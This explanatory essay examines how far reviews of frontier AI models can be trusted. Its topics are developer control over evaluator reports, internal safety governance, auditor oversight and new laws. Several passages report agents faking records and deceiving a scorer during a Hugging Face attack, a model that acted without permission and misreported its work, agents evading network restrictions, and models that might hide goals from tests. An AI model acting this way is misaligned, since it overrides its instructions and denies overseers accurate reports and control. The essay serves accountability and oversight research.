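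A developer with the right to approve the whole text can influence every sentence, the tone, and the order of the findings. Even if the developer never objects, the reviewer writes knowing that it could. Praise in such a report therefore deserves less weight, but criticism doesn't, because the developer approved it despite having a reason to remove it.

A developer that can't edit a report may still benefit from choosing when it is published. If the developer announces at launch that outsiders have tested the model, and their report appears six weeks later, many customers will have decided to use the model before they can read the caveats. The findings will still be true, but they may describe an old version. Some delays improve a report. METR's team wrote reports for OpenAI after its first and second visits, but discovered the agents' faked records only on its third. Readers can compare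 the dates of the tests, the release and the report, and check whether anyone explains the gaps.

A company's power to prevent publication does the most damage, because the public then sees only the reports the company allows. As the earlier calculation showed, even a perfect reviewer can't make up for that. Even if the company never uses its veto, having one lowers the value of a favourable report, because outsiders can't tell whether the company has used it. Announcing the review and the report's publication date at the start weakens the veto, since people will notice if nothing appears.

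### METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol

The "note on independence" at the top of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol post is a good example for learning to read such statements. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the whole post, not just the parts that might contain confidential information. Lawyers might check only for secrets, but a communications team also looks after the company's image.

METR explains in a footnote that the two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would use this right to check for confidential material, not to approve METR's conclusions about safety or risk. Because the understanding was informal, OpenAI could presumably have ignored it without breaking the contract.

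METR then reports that it made no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of OpenAI's review, and no other changes that it considered problematic. This statement is specific, and METR would risk its reputation if it were false, so it deserves a good deal of trust. But it doesn't cover anything METR may have left out of the draft because it expected OpenAI to object.

According to the footnote, METR was free to publish anything that depended only on information that is now public, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability".

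A reader can use this information to sort METR's findings by the evidence behind them. METR's time-horizon figures come largely from running a model that OpenAI has since released, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep a bad result secret for long. But METR's reassurance that OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies rests partly on incidents that OpenAI shared privately. If METR had concluded from the same incidents that OpenAI's monitoring was poor, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that. The reassurance may well be right, but it deserves less weight than it would if METR had been free to publish the opposite.

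The terms can also differ between two reports by the same reviewer on the same developer. In the Hugging Face investigation two months later, METR and Redwood Research could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. This time METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. METR stands by its substantive claims, but changes of emphasis matter in a long report because many people will read only the first few pages.

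Some pressure on reviewers comes from outside the contract. METR disclosed that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Staff who talk to reviewers may feel similar pressure. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), one of three dismissed researchers says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, while OpenAI says it fired all three for mishandling sensitive information.

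### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised to let embedded evaluators publish freely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

Two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they were worried about leaks to rivals. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have evolved by 8 October.

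Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had already worked with that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while the two sides establish a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports and that it normally redacts confidential information.

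Reuters relied on unnamed sources for its account of the talks, so it is hard to know how much the companies asked for or later conceded. Anthropic's policy on new firms is more certain because Anthropic confirmed it. That policy is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise unless key findings are exempt. It also applies to the reviewers least able to resist, since a new firm has no record with Anthropic and probably wants another contract. It isn't clear whether Anthropic counts Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as new. Faculty had worked with Anthropic before, and in September Anthropic said the two were still working out how Faculty would report its findings.

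OpenAI's denial also leaves a gap, because a company that doesn't approve the text can still remove much of it if the company decides what is confidential. The contract clause that Reuters saw requires the company's consent to publish confidential information. Such clauses are common in business, and they do little harm in a contract with a caterer, who has no need to publish what they learn. But almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so a broad definition of "confidential" could cover the findings themselves. Anyone who sees the terms should check whether the definition exempts the reviewer's conclusions and who settles disagreements.

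Reviewers can set their own terms. The evaluators' public letter of September, signed by more than 200 researchers, calls for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Apollo Research has a rule against accepting work that would misrepresent its research or results, which is useful if it can afford to turn work down. The voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September includes independent evaluation but, according to Reuters, doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

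### The right to disclose limits

Some findings shouldn't be public, such as a working method for defeating a safeguard. A reviewer can keep them secret and still protect readers if it has the right to say publicly what the developer refused or removed, and how that weakens its conclusions.

Suppose a reviewer examines the monitors from the earlier example and finds that they cover every agent in the company, but that an agent can often switch them off. The developer reasonably removes the chapter on switching them off because it would help attackers. If the reviewer can't mention the cut, the public sees only the good result, and most readers will take the report as approval of the monitors.

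A reviewer with the right to disclose limits could add: "We also tested whether an agent could switch the monitors off. The developer removed our results on security grounds. Nothing in this report supports the claim that the monitors would resist such an attempt." The method stays secret, but readers learn that the most important claim has no published support. They might also become slightly less confident in that claim, since developers have more reason to remove bad results than good ones.

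If a reviewer has the right to disclose that the developer made cuts, and always uses it, a report with no such notice is one from which nothing important was removed. Without that right, a report that mentions no cuts may be complete or may have lost its main finding. The safest practice is to include a statement about redactions in every report, even when the developer cut nothing. Otherwise a notice can look like an accusation, and a reviewer who values the relationship with the developer may be tempted to leave it out.

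METR and Redwood Research state on the cover of their Hugging Face report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. METR says it worked with OpenAI to describe each cut in words both could accept. If they couldn't agree on how to describe an important cut, readers would at least have known from the cover statement that something was missing.

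Readers can also see the cuts in the public report. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets, so readers can tell which words are the agents' own. In a footnote on the length of the transcripts, METR notes that OpenAI removed some numbers.

The cover statement still depends on METR's judgment of what was important, and it addresses only the questions METR had agreed to answer, none of which concerned OpenAI's safeguards.

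Even a very short list of what was cut from a report can be useful. After METR published its 2025 report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR posted such a list in an online comment. METR had removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report, and details and exact wording from the "assurance checklist" that OpenAI had answered. Sato repeated that none of this affected METR's conclusions. The checklist wording is probably the most important cut, because without it readers can't check how firm OpenAI's assurances were.

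A reviewer can also show the full text to someone other than the developer. Canada's ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. If a government institute had read the full report and confirmed that the public version was a fair summary, the redactions would matter less. According to thezvi, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

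### Comparing the developer's summary with the report

Many people will read only the developer's press release or system card, and either can omit an important caveat even if every sentence in it is accurate. The simplest check is to list the limitations in the reviewer's report and look for each one in the developer's summary. The summary may also overstate what the reviewers did, for example by saying they "validated" a safeguard when they only read a description of it.

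Sometimes the developer's account is more precise. Sato acknowledged that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 was clearer about which version METR had tested than METR's own report was.

The Hugging Face incident is a documented but mild case of missing caveats. OpenAI and METR both published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) introduces METR and Redwood Research's work as "an independent investigation of model alignment issues involved in this incident". That passage doesn't mention OpenAI's power to redact the report or the questions that the agreement excluded. The introduction to OpenAI's longer technical report also omits these terms when it describes a "third-party assessment" that informed the company's own analysis.

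METR explains the terms in its opening pages, and says that it didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming the report's claims was out of scope. Someone who read only OpenAI's introductions could easily believe that METR had checked the company's account and its planned fixes. OpenAI doesn't claim this, and its post links to METR's report, so the omission looks more like brevity than an attempt to mislead.

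The two accounts also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions online were "a primary driver" of the incident. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that within hours of finding each other, the agents had confirmed they could generate the answer to any task, and that they then spent nearly all their effort trying to convince the scorer they had obtained it legitimately.

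This matters because looking up an answer is ordinary cheating, while fooling the scorer is closer to deception. OpenAI does disclose this later in the same post, where it explains that most agents already had the right answer and that many kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer. But it doesn't include concealment in its list of four patterns behind the incident, though it may have counted it under cheating. METR made the agents' efforts to fake their own records one of its three main findings.

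Reading both reports can also fill gaps in the developer's account. Forlini points out that OpenAI's 37-page technical report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. According to METR's 91-page report, the researchers clearly told each agent to use only one specified weakness in the target program and warned that it would fail the task if it used another method. This makes it hard to blame the agents' cheating on a vague prompt.

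## Judging a developer's internal review

Outsiders usually learn about a developer's internal reviews only from what the company publishes. A reader can still judge one by finding out who inside the company had the power to block the release, and whether the company has ever given anything up because of a bad result.

### Who tests, who advises and who decides

The table compares the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so readers may need to check which version applied to a given model.

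| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests and drafts | In-house specialists | In-house safety teams | In-house specialists |
| Who advises | Other employees, and usually some outside experts | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees | Internal safety reviewers |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | A governance body inside the company |
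| What reaches the board | The report, the internal criticism and the decision, after approval | Whatever its safety committee asks for; the board can reverse a decision | The framework is vague about this |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects some of the company's directors and receives the same papers as the board. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves.

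At Anthropic and OpenAI, the person responsible for the company's commercial success also makes the final decision on safety, unless the board steps in. The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are employees too. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the group's leaders serve one-year terms, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. A leader who will soon need another job in the company has a reason not to block a launch, though short terms may also prevent complacency.

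Outside review plays a small part in these rules. Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a model has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also ask for one. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report. Anthropic also promises a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, but that check doesn't cover whether its conclusions were right.

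### Signs that the review could have gone badly

A genuine internal review needs reviewers who do not report to the team that wants to ship the product. Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing team whose job is to criticise colleagues' safety arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists two internal reviewers separately from its four main authors, and Anthropic also published the reviewers' assessment. Both reviewers worked for Anthropic, but readers could compare the two documents and see where colleagues disagreed, which most system cards don't allow.

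Internal disagreement should reach the people who can overrule the chief executive. Anthropic's policy does fairly well here, because the board and the Trust receive the internal criticism along with the report. But they normally receive it after the decision, so a director who shares a reviewer's worry has to reverse the decision instead of delaying it. The best evidence that dissent gets a hearing would be a published case in which staff objected, the board heard them and the company explained its answer. If a long report on an uncertain danger records no dissent, either nobody looked hard for problems or somebody removed the objections.

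The company should also set its thresholds before it sees the results. Outsiders can check this in Anthropic's change log. On 8 July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research, explaining that a model would not cross it if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it enough to keep overall progress constant. The August Risk Report describes the company's position on 15 July, only a week after the revision. The same threshold helps determine when an outside review is compulsory.

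The change may well be sensible, since Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration, which it admits has been hard to define. thezvi finds the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. He also expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or a rival would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. A reader can't rule that out when the definition changes so close to the assessment.

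Finally, a report should contain evidence against its own conclusion, as the August report does. Among other things, Anthropic disclosed that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring, and that its training had put more pressure on models' visible reasoning than it should have. thezvi writes that much of this disclosure was voluntary. He also complains that Anthropic several times concedes an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. That is a little harsh, because Anthropic did allow for uncertainty by rating the risk from misaligned models as "low" when its main argument pointed to "very low".

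His objection to the argument about monitoring is more serious. Anthropic relies partly on the claim that it would notice if its models were badly misbehaving. But in 141,006 cases, models in a test had internet access they weren't supposed to have, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. A company whose safety case relies on its noticing trouble should explain why it didn't notice these incidents sooner.

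### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

Safety cases are much older than frontier AI, and one of their best-studied failures involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and published the Nimrod Review in 2009.

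BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case over the previous few years for a team at the Ministry of Defence, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work should have identified the danger that leaking fuel could reach a very hot air duct. Haddon-Cave concluded that it failed largely because nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for some 30 years, and treated the safety case as a way to document that belief. When BAE Systems handed over the work as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ approved the work without properly checking it.

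The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was detailed, the customer reviewed it and an outside adviser signed it. But the review wasn't genuine, because the safety case would have come out favourable whether or not the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave suggested calling such documents "risk cases" instead, because people who set out to write a safety case tend to look for evidence of safety.

One survey at Anthropic had a similar weakness. Anthropic relied mainly on this survey of 16 employees to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the company's research. It reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), three had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic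 followed up with them.

The people who said yes may have misread the question. But METR warns that the follow-up may have pressured them, and a company that questions only the inconvenient answers will tend to get the result it expected. A fairer procedure would also question some of the people who said no, and publish both sets of answers.

The argument from thirty years of safe flying also has a counterpart in AI, which is that a model has been on the market for weeks and nothing terrible has happened. That record is good evidence against common, visible failures, but much weaker evidence against rare failures or ones the model has a reason to postpone.

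### METR's checks of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has checked several of Anthropic's internal reports, which gives outsiders an unusual chance to see how good the reports were before external review. In August 2025, METR received the unredacted pilot report, which covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would sabotage work or oversight, along with the internal review and samples of test data. METR mainly examined Anthropic's argument rather than testing the models, and it asked for more evidence where the argument depended on something it could not see.

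One of those questions exposed a mistake. Anthropic's case relied partly on reading the models' written reasoning, so it mattered whether training had penalised them for expressing bad intentions. Anthropic first told METR that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The staff who gave the first answer may have believed it, but the internal process had let an important and doubtful claim through.

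METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims almost by instinct, without writing down any reasoning a monitor could catch. METR also thought the model might recognise tests more often than Anthropic allowed for. An early draft of the review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, mostly because Anthropic had fixed or answered the others.

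METR could not verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more compute had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's.

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, which began in February 2026, was more critical. METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests would have caught hidden aims, since the model could probably tell that many of the tests were artificial. It also found the survey of 16 people far too weak to show what the model couldn't do. It marked itself "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic revised its report, and METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones.

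METR again agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. METR's agreement deserves a little less weight than its criticisms because Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though METR was free throughout to say that a review was under way.

In May, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report which argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the report's conclusion because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic then prepared changes,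 but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the updated text, still finds the support inadequate.

An internal report can reach a conclusion that is probably right by an argument that does not establish it. This does little harm for the model in question, but if the same weak method would also have cleared a more dangerous model, the next favourable report deserves little trust. Each time METR reviewed a model, people were already using it, so the reviews corrected what Anthropic wrote but came too late to affect the original release decisions. A reader can check later reports for changes in practice. One good test is whether Anthropic followed METR's advice to extend its monitoring of Claude Code from about 10% of use to nearly all of it.

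### Does a bad result change the decision?

In September 2026, an internal review apparently stopped a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. The model was more persistent than its predecessor on hard tasks. But according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

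OpenAI gave up a planned launch, and its head of safety explained the reasons in public. This is real evidence in the company's favour, but OpenAI also had other reasons to wait. An agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, so a company that cared only about sales might have held it back too. OpenAI had also disclosed three days earlier that an agent in training had got past its network restrictions. A different model was responsible, but another incident soon after a launch would have been very damaging.

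Such a delay is decent evidence that a review is genuine, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a company with a genuine review shelves one model in ten, and a company whose review is for show shelves one in thirty, for commercial or public-relations reasons. These rates are guesses. A reader who thought the two kinds of company equally likely should, after seeing a model shelved, be 75% confident that the review is genuine. An on-time launch should lower the reader's confidence only from 50% to about 48%, because even a genuine review lets most models through.

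Outsiders could learn more if OpenAI published the bar, the date it set the bar and the model's scores. Knowing what happened to the model afterwards would also help. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the problem and keep refining the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6. If GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, scored better on the same tests of honesty and authorisation, the delay probably achieved something. Jain's high bar was for models that reach users, and shelving the launch did not by itself prevent OpenAI from using the model internally.

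In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which many people had read as a promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

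Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and the other is when all its serious competitors have strong safety measures that it can't yet match. Anthropic concedes it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies. It can still pause in other cases, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

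In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy defends the changes. The post points out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for making those commitments seem firmer than they were. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

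Anthropic's argument is coherent, and a lone pause might achieve little. But competition was also the main reason to want a binding promise, because a company needs no promise to do what doesn't put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic also removed the pledge before it had to act on it, so outsiders never saw whether it would have done so. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar escape clause, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

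Under Anthropic's old policy, releasing a model after finding its safeguards inadequate would have been a visible breach. Now Anthropic can publish the same finding, argue that rivals pose the same danger, and release the model without breaking its rules. A reader should therefore look for that argument in each Risk Report and check that the board and the Trust approved it.

These two cases don't show that OpenAI's internal review is stronger than Anthropic's. OpenAI made one cautious decision that no outsider could have forced on it, and it could decide differently next time. Anthropic weakened a rule, but that doesn't prove it has released a model it believed to be unsafe.

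### Whether staff can speak

An internal review depends on employees willing to report bad news. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes the company as saying on 1 October that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really fired because he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.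 Balesni denies sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires three safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers wrote in their open letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI replied on 9 October, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also agreed with the researchers that being able to monitor models is important, and said it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

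Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A researcher can raise valid concerns and also break a rule about confidential information, and a company can enforce a real rule selectively. Privacy is a fair reason for OpenAI not to publish the details, but it also prevents outsiders from checking its account. The board's safety committee, to which the researchers addressed their letter, could ask someone independent to examine the evidence and report only whether it supported the dismissals. Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far, and in November OpenAI signed an agreement with METR for one of its four outside assessments.

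The effect on colleagues doesn't depend on who is right. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He has an interest in the dispute, but cautious employees who don't know what the three did wrong will probably avoid outside reviewers altogether. Clear written rules on what staff may tell a reviewer would reduce the problem.

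Anthropic's written policies protect staff who raise safety concerns beyond what whistleblower laws require. Staff can report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, the board receives quarterly updates on these reports, and the company promises to prevent retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns. During the pilot review, METR asked whether anyone had reported a breach related to sabotage risks, and Anthropic said that nobody had. That answer is reassuring only if staff trust the reporting channel. A few reports that led to visible corrections would be better evidence of that trust than an absence of reports.

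## Who checks the reviewers

Nobody currently has the power to inspect an AI evaluator's work or to bar the evaluator from doing more reviews. If METR or Faculty cleared a model that turned out to be dangerous, the evaluator would lose some of its reputation and perhaps some donors or clients. A reviewer with more to lose would be less likely to let a false claim pass.

### What a careless reviewer stands to lose

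Older professions hold reviewers to account in several ways. A professional body checks their competence and accredits them before they start work. Published standards let outsiders judge the work afterwards. A client or investor who relied on a negligent report can sue, and a regulator can fine the reviewer or take away its licence. Back-checks, like those on Gujarat's pollution auditors, can catch a false report that nobody has complained about.

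These methods depend on one another. For example, AI evaluators already have a voluntary standard, AEF-1, but a reviewer can ignore it without penalty. Likewise, the threat of losing a licence deters only reviewers who think they might get caught.

The threat of a lawsuit encourages auditors to be careful, but also to write vague reports, and one large claim might bankrupt a small non-profit. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. They add that this protection shouldn't leave a gap in liability.

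Taking away a licence is a powerful but crude penalty. Arthur Andersen gave up auditing public companies in 2002, after a jury convicted it of obstructing the Enron investigation. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm was left, and large companies had four big auditors to choose from instead of five. A regulator with only a handful of qualified AI evaluators would hesitate to close one, so it would also need smaller penalties, such as fines or bans on individuals.

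### The PCAOB and a version for AI

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The US Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the board, which is a non-profit corporation. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so it doesn't need the goodwill of the auditors it inspects, although companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

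The Act provides for yearly inspections of firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and inspections at least every three years for the rest. The inspectors select some of a firm's audits, usually favouring risky ones, then read the files and question the staff. They mainly check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They found too little evidence in about 46% of the audits they examined in the 2023 inspections and about 39% in 2024. These figures overstate the problem across all audits because the inspectors look for risky ones. They also don't show how many opinions were wrong, since a poorly supported opinion can still be correct.

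The PCAOB publishes its findings on each firm, but keeps criticisms of the firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes them within a year. It can fine a firm or revoke its registration.

Some evidence suggests that inspections improve audits. For years, some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even when the auditors' clients sold shares in the United States. A 2016 study by the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries differed in other ways, but Lamoreaux found no such gap before inspections began.

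Inspectors also need to keep their plans secret. The accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and KPMG staff altered some of the files before the inspections. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also want accreditation to have several tiers and special endorsements, so that an expert in biology wouldn't need to qualify in computer security. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would have to submit to such a body but would also gain business if audits became common.

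Inspectors of AI safety reviewers could go further than the PCAOB usually does. They could read a reviewer's files to check that the report matched the test logs, then rerun a random sample of the tests on a stored copy of the same model version. Suppose they examine one review in five and recognise serious misreporting four times in five. They would then expose a given false report 16% of the time, but a reviewer that wrote one a year for five years would have a 58% chance of being exposed. That could deter a reviewer if it would lose all its future business once exposed.

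### What the laws require

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will make Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to a summary by the law firm Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. Companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that they do.

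The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", but the Act creates no body to accredit auditors and no penalty for bad ones. The Act bars payment that depends on the result. It also bars either party from having a "financial interest" in the other, but doesn't define the term. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire seems to rule out Goodfire as Anthropic's auditor. Accenture, which has a joint business with Anthropic, might still be eligible if "financial interest" means only ownership.

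The auditor may see all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The Act doesn't mention running the model or interviewing staff, so an auditor who wants to do either may have to argue for it.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. State officials also receive the redacted copy, but Brundage and colleagues think regulators should sometimes see the full report. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

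California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. Neither requires a developer to undergo an audit, but one of them, AB 1405, regulates auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law must join a public registry. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, but it doesn't test auditors' competence before registering them. A reviewer who only measures what a model can do probably wouldn't need to register.

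AB 1405's independence test is broader than Illinois's. It covers any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. Auditors also may not assess their own work. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would be much harder to defend under this test. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

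AB 1405 also requires auditors to report any material gaps in their evidence or access. But the report goes to the client, which doesn't have to publish it.

SB 813 is closer to accreditation. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must write criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. An earlier version of the bill, also included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given developers a defence against lawsuits for injury or damage if an approved body had certified the model. The enacted law makes an audit relevant in court but not conclusive. This was an important improvement, because a certificate that blocks lawsuits is most valuable to a developer whose model causes harm.

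Neither California law provides for routine inspections like the PCAOB's. Under AB 1405, the state may investigate after someone reports an auditor, but the public will rarely know enough to complain.

New York's RAISE Act (final text in the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. A developer could presumably comply by stating that none were involved. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original bill required annual third-party audits and protected whistleblowers, but that legislators removed both provisions. Another bill on the New York State Senate website would add third-party verification.

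The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter commits them to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. A developer can skip this if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

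The AI Act also lets the European Commission appoint its own experts to evaluate a model. This could be the most valuable power in any of these laws, because the developer would not choose the reviewer.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Unless Congress expressly overrode state law, a federal law such as the proposed FRONTIER Act could replace the Illinois requirements only if it mandated independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

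| | Illinois | California (SB 813, AB 1405) | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Optional | Optional | Model evaluation, with exceptions |
| Who selects the reviewer | The developer | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | The developer |
| Independence test | No financial interest between the parties | No relationship likely to impair independence | None | No financial, operational or management dependence |
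| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | No right of access, but the auditor must report gaps | No right of access | Adequate access to the model and information |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report | None required | Summary of outside involvement | Report to the EU's AI Office, and a public summary where necessary |
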